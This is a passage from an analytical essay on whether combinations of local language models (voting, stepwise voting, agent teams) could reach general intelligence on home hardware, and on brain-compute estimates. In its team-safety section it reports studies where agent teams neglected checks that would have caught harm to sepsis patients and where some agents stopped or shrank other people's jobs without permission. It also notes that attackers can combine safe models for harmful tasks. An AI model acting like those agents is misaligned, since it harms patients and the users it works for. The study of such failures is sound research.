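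Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests, so someone who writes better tests can get more out of a weak model. Formal proofs are the best case, since a proof checker accepts only correct proofs. Plans, arguments and business decisions are at the other extreme, because nobody can test them quickly, and by the time the result is known it is too late to try again.

### Voting

Without a verifier, a scaffold can collect several answers and take the most common one. The mathematics comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 84% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them. With two possible answers, voting improves accuracy only if each voter is right more than half the time. With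 many possible answers, the threshold is lower, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one.

Brown and colleagues found that a majority vote often fails to pick the right answer even when the model has generated it. Llama 3 8B produced the right answer to 82.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and to 98.4% in 10,000. But selecting one answer per problem, by majority vote or with a separate model trained to score answers, solved at most 40.5% of them with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000.

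The arithmetic for five voters assumed that they make their mistakes independently, which language models don't. The usual correction uses the average correlation between voters' errors, ρ, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the voters always fail together. Then n voters are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes. However large n gets, the result never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are worth about ten.

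This count measures how steady the vote is. The vote's maximum accuracy depends on which questions the voters tend to get wrong together. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) implies that with an unlimited number of voters, the majority is wrong on exactly those questions where a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest averages 72.5%, and unlimited voting raises that only to 75%. Voters with the same average but independent mistakes would approach 100%.

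One possible remedy is to use different models, or to make one model approach the problem in different ways. *Model Capability Dominates* tested the second idea in a mathematics contest, on a single data-centre graphics card, by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first. Varying the strategy didn't help, and the underlying model's ability mattered much more.

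Different models also share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

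Some of this agreement isn't really error. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on seven of these at least 36 of them picked the same wrong option. At least some of the time the test itself was at fault. Guessing is also a low baseline, since people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong answers. Still, results from actual votes point the same way:

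- Fifteen models answered questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- Nine models acted as judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best judge among them. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.
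- Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek voted on stock trades in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026). Their errors had a correlation of 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, and independent voters would have reached 64.9%. Working back from that second figure, each model alone was right about 60% of the time, so the vote added nothing.

The finding about accurate models suggests that combining many local models is less likely to produce a strong system. Distillation from the same few large models probably makes local models' mistakes even more alike.

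### Small steps

Errors that spoil a run of five or ten programming problems do far more damage over a thousand steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about once in 23,000 tries (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% increases that chance to 37%, so a small improvement per step makes a large difference over a long task.

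One way to get that improvement is to vote on every step instead of on the final result. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER that does this. It gives each step to a fresh call, which receives only the information it needs for that step. The scaffold collects answers until one is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the result to the next step. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

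pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate per step from one in 100 to about one in a million. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. At the same 99% accuracy, a lead of two gives a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, and a lead of four gives a 99% chance of completing a million.

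Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that leading reasoning models, working alone, failed almost every time beyond five or six disks. MAKER made every move correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, and requiring a lead of three votes for each move.

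Independent errors also mattered for MAKER. It threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such answers suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong and that it was likely to repeat a mistake. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times. Even so, one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

Requiring a lead of three means collecting at least three answers per step, so the whole puzzle needed more than 3.1 million model calls. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost with several models before choosing GPT-4.1 mini, which was thousands of dollars cheaper than OpenAI's reasoning models and other proprietary alternatives. The cheapest model was gpt-oss-20b, which fits on one gaming graphics card. They rejected it only because its hosting company was less reliable than OpenAI.

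A home computer could therefore do this in principle, but slowly. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the card can work on several votes at once but generally not on several steps. If an answer takes 300 tokens (an assumption) and the card writes 44 tokens per second, a million steps take about 79 days.

The puzzle was a favourable case in several ways. The prompt told the model the strategy, so each call only had to apply a known rule, and the only background it needed was the current position of the disks. Answers were short and exact, so ordinary software could count matching votes, whereas two good paragraphs or two good programs rarely match word for word. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledged this, and said they wanted to measure how reliably models carry out instructions, separately from whether they can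 work out what to do.

Most hard tasks require both finding a way to split the task and getting each step right, and some steps may be beyond the model. If the model gets a step right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three votes lowers its accuracy on that step to 23%. Meyerson and colleagues had promising early results with a version in which models also propose how to split the task and vote on the proposals, but they tested it on multiplying large numbers, another task with a well-known procedure.

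They also argued that the method could make AI safer. Each call contains only a narrow piece of the work, which makes it easier to audit and gives agents less opportunity to work together on something harmful, and small models can do most of the work. This argument is reasonable for an organisation that wants to supervise its system, but less reassuring about someone at home who doesn't want to.

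### Teams

In a team, agents have different jobs and exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of teams with single agents, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In one structure, the agents worked separately and the scaffold combined their outputs. In others, they debated as equals, reported to a lead agent, or did both. Teams and single agents were allowed the same total amount of computation.

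| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

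The average change over all tasks and structures was −0.3%. The command-line and software tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so their small differences mean little. The changes at the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be noise.

The reasons for these two extremes are fairly clear from the logs. To analyse a company, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through its filings and a third looked at its operations, without waiting for each other. The lead agent then put the findings together. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an object in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages about these tasks used up the budget that the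 single agent used to solve the problem.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This seems to favour weak models, which have more room to improve, but the rule is loose. The best team still did slightly better on office tasks, where a single agent was already above the threshold, and one team structure did 19% worse on command-line work, where a single agent was below it. The statistical model behind the rule accounted for only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it.

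The study also included no local models. All nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although the weakest, such as GPT-5 nano, are probably no better than today's good local models. Stronger models did better in every team structure. A small model would probably make a poor lead agent, because a lead agent mostly checks the other agents' work, and 9B models judge finished work badly.

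Larger teams take more work to coordinate. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications, and teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent. In larger teams, both the total number of tokens and the number per agent rose. Token counts don't measure quality, so a larger team might still build a better application.

People who combine local models also have to decide whether to mix several or call the best one repeatedly. In a method called Mixture-of-Agents, several models each write an answer and another model merges the answers. Its inventors reported in 2024 that a mixture of different models beat any single model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) introduced a version that merges several answers from one model, and this version did better than the mixture.

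*When Agents Disagree* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflict. Using different models widens the spread of answers, so the best answer is better but there are also more bad ones. A mixture of models therefore beats repeated answers from one good model when the final step selects well, and does worse when it selects poorly. The results from the fifteen models that answered questions on Colombian law fit this explanation. A perfect selector would have scored 98.4%, but a simple vote did worse than the best model alone.

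Small models are bad at selecting among candidate answers, so one good model is usually a better choice on a home computer than several weaker ones. It is also more practical, because a 17 GB model takes up most of a gaming graphics card's memory, and a scaffold that uses several models of that size has to keep loading and unloading them.

### What it costs at home

Home computers produce tokens cheaply but slowly. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is $50 per million. If a home computer uses 500 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, running it for a day costs $2.40. A 27B model on an RTX 3090 writes 3.8 million tokens in that time, so the electricity costs about $0.63 per million tokens, or about 1/80 of Astra's price. This excludes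 the price of the computer.

Qwen3.8-27B uses about 110,000 tokens per task on the current Artificial Analysis index. Thirty-two attempts of that length would take the home computer 22 hours and use about $2.20 of electricity. One attempt of the same length by Astra would cost $5.50. If the local model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt and a good verifier is available, 32 attempts will solve it 81% of the time, for less than half the price of one Astra attempt. Without a verifier, the repeated attempts help much less.

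The advantage disappears on harder tasks. A model with success rate p needs 1 ÷ p attempts on average, and each attempt by the local model costs about seven cents. If Astra solves the task on the first attempt, the local model is cheaper only when its success rate is above about 1.3%. At 0.1%, it would need a thousand attempts on average, which would take a month and cost around $70. Running several attempts at once would shorten the wait, as far as the card's memory allows. These figures are also based on both models writing equally long answers, but a stronger model may need fewer tokens.

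The same trade-off existed with hosted models in 2024. Brown and colleagues paid $10.80 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to attempt every issue in SWE-bench Lite five times, and at least one attempt was correct for 29.6% of the issues. With one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

On tasks where answers are easy to check reliably, a local model can do more than its single-attempt score suggests if the user is willing to wait while it makes many attempts. A risk assessment based on that score will therefore underestimate the risk.

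### Ten thousand agents on a frontier model

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of agents had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and the proof passed the checker Lean. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the agents took 88 hours and used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean's formal language and verify it.

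This is strong evidence that combining agents can take a model a long way. But Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that every agent ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it attempted the problem partly because of a "step change in performance" in this model. To learn what the scaffold contributed, someone would have to run it with a weaker model.

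Enough gaming cards could write the amount of text such a project needs. The agents together wrote about 410,000 tokens per second, as much as 9,300 gaming cards running a 27B model. A single card would need 94 years to write the same total. A 27B model might never produce the ideas that the proof depends on, which is a bigger obstacle. Lean can check a proof from any source, so even a tiny chance of success per attempt would be useful. But if that chance were a hundredth of the internal model's, the job might take 13 trillion tokens. The chance could also be effectively zero, as it was for Pythia on the programming contests.

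There is some evidence that less capable models can contribute to mathematics at this level. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mostly using GPT-5.6 Sol. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two such problems had been solved, and the credit is in dispute. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Buckmaster and Alpöge used models weaker than OpenAI's internal one, but these were still frontier models, and two expert mathematicians decided which ideas to pursue.

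## Whether a combination could be general intelligence, and on what hardware

The third premise is that enough combination produces general intelligence on hardware that people own. Nobody has shown this with local models. A few gaming cards may well have the raw computing power to match a human brain. But the best-known argument that they do concerns a kind of program that nobody has written yet, and the person who makes it doubts that language models will ever reach general intelligence.

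### What counts as general

Most definitions of general intelligence include a machine that can do everything a person can, but they differ on machines with uneven abilities. An example would be a scaffold of local models that did most office tasks well, such as answering letters, keeping accounts and drafting reports, but couldn't learn permanently from experience. Running the models doesn't change their weights, so after a year of use the system would have the same skills as on its first day, plus any notes the scaffold had saved.

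Some definitions of AGI are based on the range of tasks a system can do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines AGI as a system "capable of performing any task that humans can routinely perform". Taken literally, this definition excludes the office system, because people routinely learn new jobs. The system might meet a looser standard, such as doing most of the intellectual work that people do. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The office system could take over many hours of paid work and still fall short of this definition, since much valuable work is physical and somebody may still have to assign the system's tasks.

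Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) that people outperform AI mainly at "not knowing how to do a task, and then figuring it out". The office system can figure out a new task, but it then forgets what it learned. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes gave a test of autonomy in which an AI must write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human intervention. The office system would almost certainly fail this test too, because the work takes years and depends on lessons learned along the way.

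Notes can partly make up for a model's inability to learn as it works. Qwen3.8-27B can take in nearly 200,000 words at once, about as many as an employee reads and writes in 40 working days at 5,000 words a day. Beyond that, the scaffold has to select which notes to load, and a bad selection means the model repeats an old mistake. The owner could also retrain the model overnight on its own records, but it is uncertain whether this would teach new skills without damaging old ones. The inability to learn comes at least partly from how people use these models, so it may not be permanent.

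The risk from a system depends more on its abilities than on whether it is called AGI. A system that never learns could send convincing fraudulent letters every day. Running a hidden business for a year while investigators try to close it would require both learning and autonomy, and a system that counts as AGI because of its breadth might have neither.

### General ability from limited parts

The idea that many limited systems could together form a general one is older than today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had pictured advanced AI too much like a mind. He wrote that people would be inclined to say general, high-level AI had arrived if a coordinated pool of AI systems could together do theoretical physics and biomedical research, discuss tasks in conversation, design spacecraft and automate the development of the next AI systems.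 No single system in the pool would have to do all of this. Drexler called the idea comprehensive AI services. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" conveys the same breadth as "general" in AGI without implying a single agent.

In Drexler's picture, each service calls on narrower ones, much as ordinary software does. When no existing service meets a demand, development services create one. Some propose designs, others build and test them, and others look for faults. Learning also happens during development, when developers collect data from many copies of a product, train a better version centrally and send it out. The pool of services as a whole can therefore learn even if no product changes through its own experience. By this standard, the office system could be part of a general intelligence, provided a developer received its records and sent back a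 better version.

Drexler's pool of services is general because it includes services that develop new ones. A home scaffold has a set of services but none that can do this, because training a new model takes a data centre.

Tomašev and colleagues update the idea for agents built on language models. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general alone. Their example is a financial report that several agents prepare together. In a comparison by Kim, Gu and colleagues, teams had their largest advantage over single agents on this kind of task.

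Tomašev and colleagues argue, mostly on economic grounds, that a network of agents could become a general intelligence. A frontier model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and developers build specialised agents to meet the demand. Common standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other then let one agent find and use another's skills. As connecting agents gets cheaper, the network becomes denser. The change to general intelligence could be gradual, or it could come suddenly when someone introduces a better program for distributing the work. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people might not notice it at first. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects.

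This is a hypothesis, supported by examples and economic reasoning, and it depends on the agents having different strengths. Suppose that ten agents can each do 60% of all tasks, and that the scaffold always sends a task to an agent that can do it. If their abilities are independent, together they cover

1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%

of tasks. If they are ten copies of one model, they still cover 60%. Local models are probably closer to the second case than the first, given how many mistakes language models share. Agents can differ in their tools, but a single agent can also have several tools.

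Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that digital agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work at cross-purposes. Copies can still interfere with each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents in which each agent requested one of two services. In some groups every agent received the same number with its instructions, and in others each agent received a different number. Both sets of groups used the same numbers overall. In two of the models tested, agents in both sets also chose each service at nearly the same overall rate, yet the groups whose members had different numbers wasted markedly less capacity. A likely reason is that copies with identical input tend to make the same choice at the same moment.

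A combination of models can be spread across many computers. A 27B model that writes 44 tokens per second produces roughly 200 bytes of text each second. Any home internet connection can carry that, so thousands of privately owned machines could work together by exchanging messages. Splitting one huge model across those machines would be much harder, because the parts would have to exchange far more data for every token. The main difficulty with a network of agents is getting useful work out of so many of them, and most of the teams measured so far were much smaller.

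### Whether language models lack something

Byrnes thinks that no arrangement of language models will be enough for general intelligence. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts from the help these models still need from people. A model can do parts of running a company, but somebody has to keep stepping in to assign tasks and keep the project on course. Groups of people run companies without such help from a more intelligent being.

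Byrnes then points to the human brain as proof that a better method exists. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with a single, unmodified brain design, though our ancestors needed none of these on the savannah. The design has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify. Byrnes infers from this that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", a learning method that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. A person operating an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves within hours, without anyone running a research project first. In Byrnes's view, developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering, and more scaffolding would be another such workaround.

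The brain shows that some other algorithm can do these things, but not that language models can't do them by a different route. Byrnes acknowledges this by presenting the stronger claim as a belief, without arguing for it. One reply is that with so much money at stake, somebody would have found such a core by now. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but gives a few examples of simple ideas that came late, such as wheels on suitcases. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

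AI then helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. This proof and the Navier–Stokes result count against part of Byrnes's position. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that a human-level AGI would have to invent science and technology as well as John von Neumann could, and was quite confident that this would need important new ideas in AI. Systems built on language models have now done original mathematics at a very high level. Mathematics suits them unusually well, though, because they start from a problem someone else has stated, while a company's founders have to decide what to attempt. The new results are therefore weaker evidence about autonomy over long projects than about originality, and they came from systems far stronger than a local model.

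A fair test would give a scaffold an unfamiliar job for several months, without human help, and compare its work at the start and the end. If it improved as much as a new employee does, Byrnes's case would be much weaker.

Byrnes and Drexler disagree about whether general ability needs a new algorithm, but neither view supports the third premise as stated. In Drexler's view, the home scaffold lacks the means to develop new services, while in Byrnes's view it runs the wrong kind of program. The patchwork hypothesis is more compatible with the premise, but it concerns large networks of varied agents and has little bearing on one gaming computer running copies of one model.

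### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Drexler expected that building general ability from services would make it easier to control. A translation service turns one text into another and then stops. Making it more intelligent improves its translations without giving it any aims in the world. A group of goal-directed agents also doesn't amount to one agent with one goal. Suppose three agents vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. A majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking to pursue. Developers can also use some services to look for faults in others.

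A team of language models can neglect something that any of its members would have taken care of alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams*, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000. They had to choose between lives and money, because they couldn't meet both goals on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Catching 27 cases, the fewest that would meet the first goal, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even with no false alarms.

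A single agent did the whole job in one condition. In the other, a manager agent divided it among eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. All nine agents ran on the same model, and each combination of model and set-up had about 30 runs. The team's program caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases with every model:

| Model | Change in share of cases caught, team against single agent |
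|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the difference is 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to trade page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the others lost between 12 and 17. A test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, and a team's good result on one task may not carry over to another.

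Logs from the sepsis task suggest that teams differed from single agents because agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. They tended to stay within their own part of the job. In a statistical analysis, differences in the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. On the news task, these differences explained much less of the gap, and did so consistently for only one model.

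Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat gave mixed results. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

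The agents in these teams shared one goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when each agent works for a different person and all of them draw on the same limited resource. They created 77 scenarios and used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. For Claude Opus 5, three of the four settings gave these results, as a share of the best possible outcome or, for the clinic, the share of urgent patients successfully booked:

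| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, able to communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for changes to software | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings. A single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. Team members nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had often committed to the order before reading the request. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed runs with Opus 5.

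More agents made some of these problems worse. When groups sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Better rules helped here too. With a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable work first, groups of four and eight outperformed the single agent. In the clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%.

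Neither study included a local model, and the harm in both came mostly from neglect and poor coordination, with no sign of agents plotting together. But both show that safety training for each agent doesn't guarantee a safe team. The remedies are simple, often just a few sentences in the instructions, so a careful person could use them at home. However, the owner has to want to use them, and may have trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The models in a combination can also come from different sources. Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who showed that an attacker can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of them can do reliably alone.

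Tomašev and colleagues think that a network of agents might still be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can inspect the messages the agents exchange. They propose markets in which every agent has an identity tied to a legal owner and automatic rules can halt suspicious activity. The proposal is plausible for agents that need to trade with others, but an owner whose agents all run on private machines doesn't need to join such a market.

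### Estimating what a brain computes

The argument about local models would also fail if a home computer had nowhere near enough computing power for general intelligence. Nobody knows how much is enough, so people who estimate it usually start from the human brain.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. Carlsmith gave most weight to a method that counts what the brain's parts do. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is

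(10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Carlsmith presented these figures as rough, noting that neuroscientists have no consensus on the subject and that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards lower numbers.

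Byrnes used the lower end of the ranges, with at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one operation for each, and treated the resulting 10¹⁴ operations a second as a generous upper limit. Byrnes argued that a programmer who understood the brain's method could write it far more efficiently than by copying the brain cell by cell, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. On this basis Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090, the top card of the time, could run a human-level AGI at human speed, assuming that people had already known how to build such a system for a few years.

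Dividing each estimate by the peak speed of an RTX 5090, about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, gives the number of current cards needed:

| Estimate | Operations per second | RTX 5090 cards at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of range | 10¹³ | 0.05 |
| Byrnes, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 0.5 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 5 |
| Carlsmith, high end of range | 10¹⁷ | 480 |
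| Median of 108 forecasters, quoted by Byrnes | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1,400 |
| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 4.8 million |

Whether a single graphics card could run a general intelligence at human speed depends on which estimate of the required computation one uses. If a generally intelligent program needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, one card would run it at about a fifth of human speed. Running around the clock, it would still do about five hours of human thinking a day, so the slower speed wouldn't matter much for some purposes.

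Memory is a separate limit. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of useful information. That would fit in the card's 32 GB, and the card could read all of it about 180 times a second. In 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 GB, after a reader pointed to Kim Peek, a man who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Storing 100 GB would take four RTX 5090s, each of which could read its 25 GB share about 70 times a second. Byrnes kept the original odds after this correction. One of Byrnes's main reasons for doubt was that the program might need to store something for every synapse, which would take 10 to 100 TB, or about 310 to 3,100 cards.

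If Carlsmith's middle estimate and Byrnes's corrected one are about right, around five gaming cards would have enough speed and memory. A home computer with that many cards is expensive, but a private person can own one. The estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of hundreds, and at the high end only data centres could be relied on to have enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested much lower requirements. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, he guesses that a superintelligence could probably run human-level thought at human speed on a 286, a processor from 1982. He also guesses that human programmers might eventually do the same on a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes knew of no written justification for either guess and doubted the first. A 286 can address only 16 MB of memory, which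 seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world, and it may be too slow even to process live video.

If Yudkowsky is right, limited computing power would not prevent a personal computer from running a general intelligence. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* describes a single Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, as almost certainly safe and the ten largest supercomputers as almost certainly able to run a very powerful AGI. It raises the question of where the safe limit lies between them, which nobody has a method for answering.

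### Enough hardware for which program?

Some people conclude directly from these estimates that preventing AGI is close to impossible. They argue that ordinary computers already hold conversations and play chess, both of which people once regarded as signs of intelligence, and that if Byrnes or Yudkowsky is right, computers able to run AGI are already in millions of homes. To prevent AGI, governments would then have to take those machines away or suppress the knowledge of how to program them, and knowledge is even harder to control than hardware.

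The estimates support this statement:

- There is some program that would be a general intelligence if it ran on a home computer.

The argument about local models needs a different one:

- The models that people can download today, suitably combined, are such a program.

A computer can be powerful enough to run a program before anyone knows how to create it. For example, Byrnes estimates that a neural network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess better than any human. At 16 bits each, 50 million parameters take up 100 MB. Home computers had that much memory many years before anybody knew how to train such a network. Similarly, Carlsmith says that estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain hold only "given the right software", which may be very hard to create.

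The computing power that one method needs is also a poor guide to what another method needs for the same job. Byrnes's example is a program that imitates the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. The console's processor ran at about 3 MHz, but an exact imitation needed a computer running at 3 GHz, a thousand times faster. Looser imitations ran the same games on a 25 MHz machine. The brain estimates suggest what a program that works like a brain might need. A system built on language models works differently and might need much more. Byrnes thought that a language model with some additions might pass a less demanding test of AGI by brute force, but that the model "might be huge". If so, a home computer might be able to run a future program but not any combination of language models that does the same work.

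The card's peak speed is also a misleading guide because of the way people run local models today. Memory limits a 27B model on an RTX 5090 to about 5.7 × 10¹² operations a second, which is just over half the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range and 1/175 of the middle one. Running many copies at once uses more of the card, but each copy still has the same abilities. The comparison between brains and graphics cards therefore gives no reason to think that the model is big enough for general intelligence, though it doesn't prove that the model is too small, since a different method might need fewer operations than the brain.

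Somebody would also have to create the unknown program. Byrnes thinks that this could happen on home hardware too, because people learn so much faster than language models do. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁴ operations a second a brain uses

10¹⁴ × 6.3 × 10⁸ = 6.3 × 10²² operations

in growing up. One RTX 5090 at peak speed would take nine or ten years to do that much, and ten cards about a year. At Carlsmith's middle estimate the same ten cards would need almost a decade. Even that is about a ninth of what it would take them to train a 27B language model from scratch. But all of this assumes that somebody has discovered the brain's way of learning, and neuroscientists still have dozens of conflicting theories about how its main part works.

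The two routes to general intelligence on home computers would therefore call for different precautions. If it comes from combining language models, published weights, scaffolds and connections between machines all matter, and restricting new releases could slow it down. If it comes from a new algorithm, as Byrnes expects, keeping today's models off home computers would do little to prevent it, because the danger would come from a research paper and some code. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups could then train such a system themselves.

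## Misuse when no provider can monitor or withdraw the model

The fourth premise is that these systems could do great harm, whether or not they amount to general intelligence. The best evidence that people could use them to do harm deliberately comes from hacking. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model that builds working attacks on software nearly as well as a model that Anthropic had kept from general release in April. Z.ai's model is too large for almost any home computer, and people who follow the subject still disagree about how much additional harm it has caused.

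### What a provider gives up

A company that runs a model on its own servers can intervene at any time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes how the company loses this ability once the weights are public.

| Power | Model on the provider's servers | Copy on a private computer |
|---|---|---|
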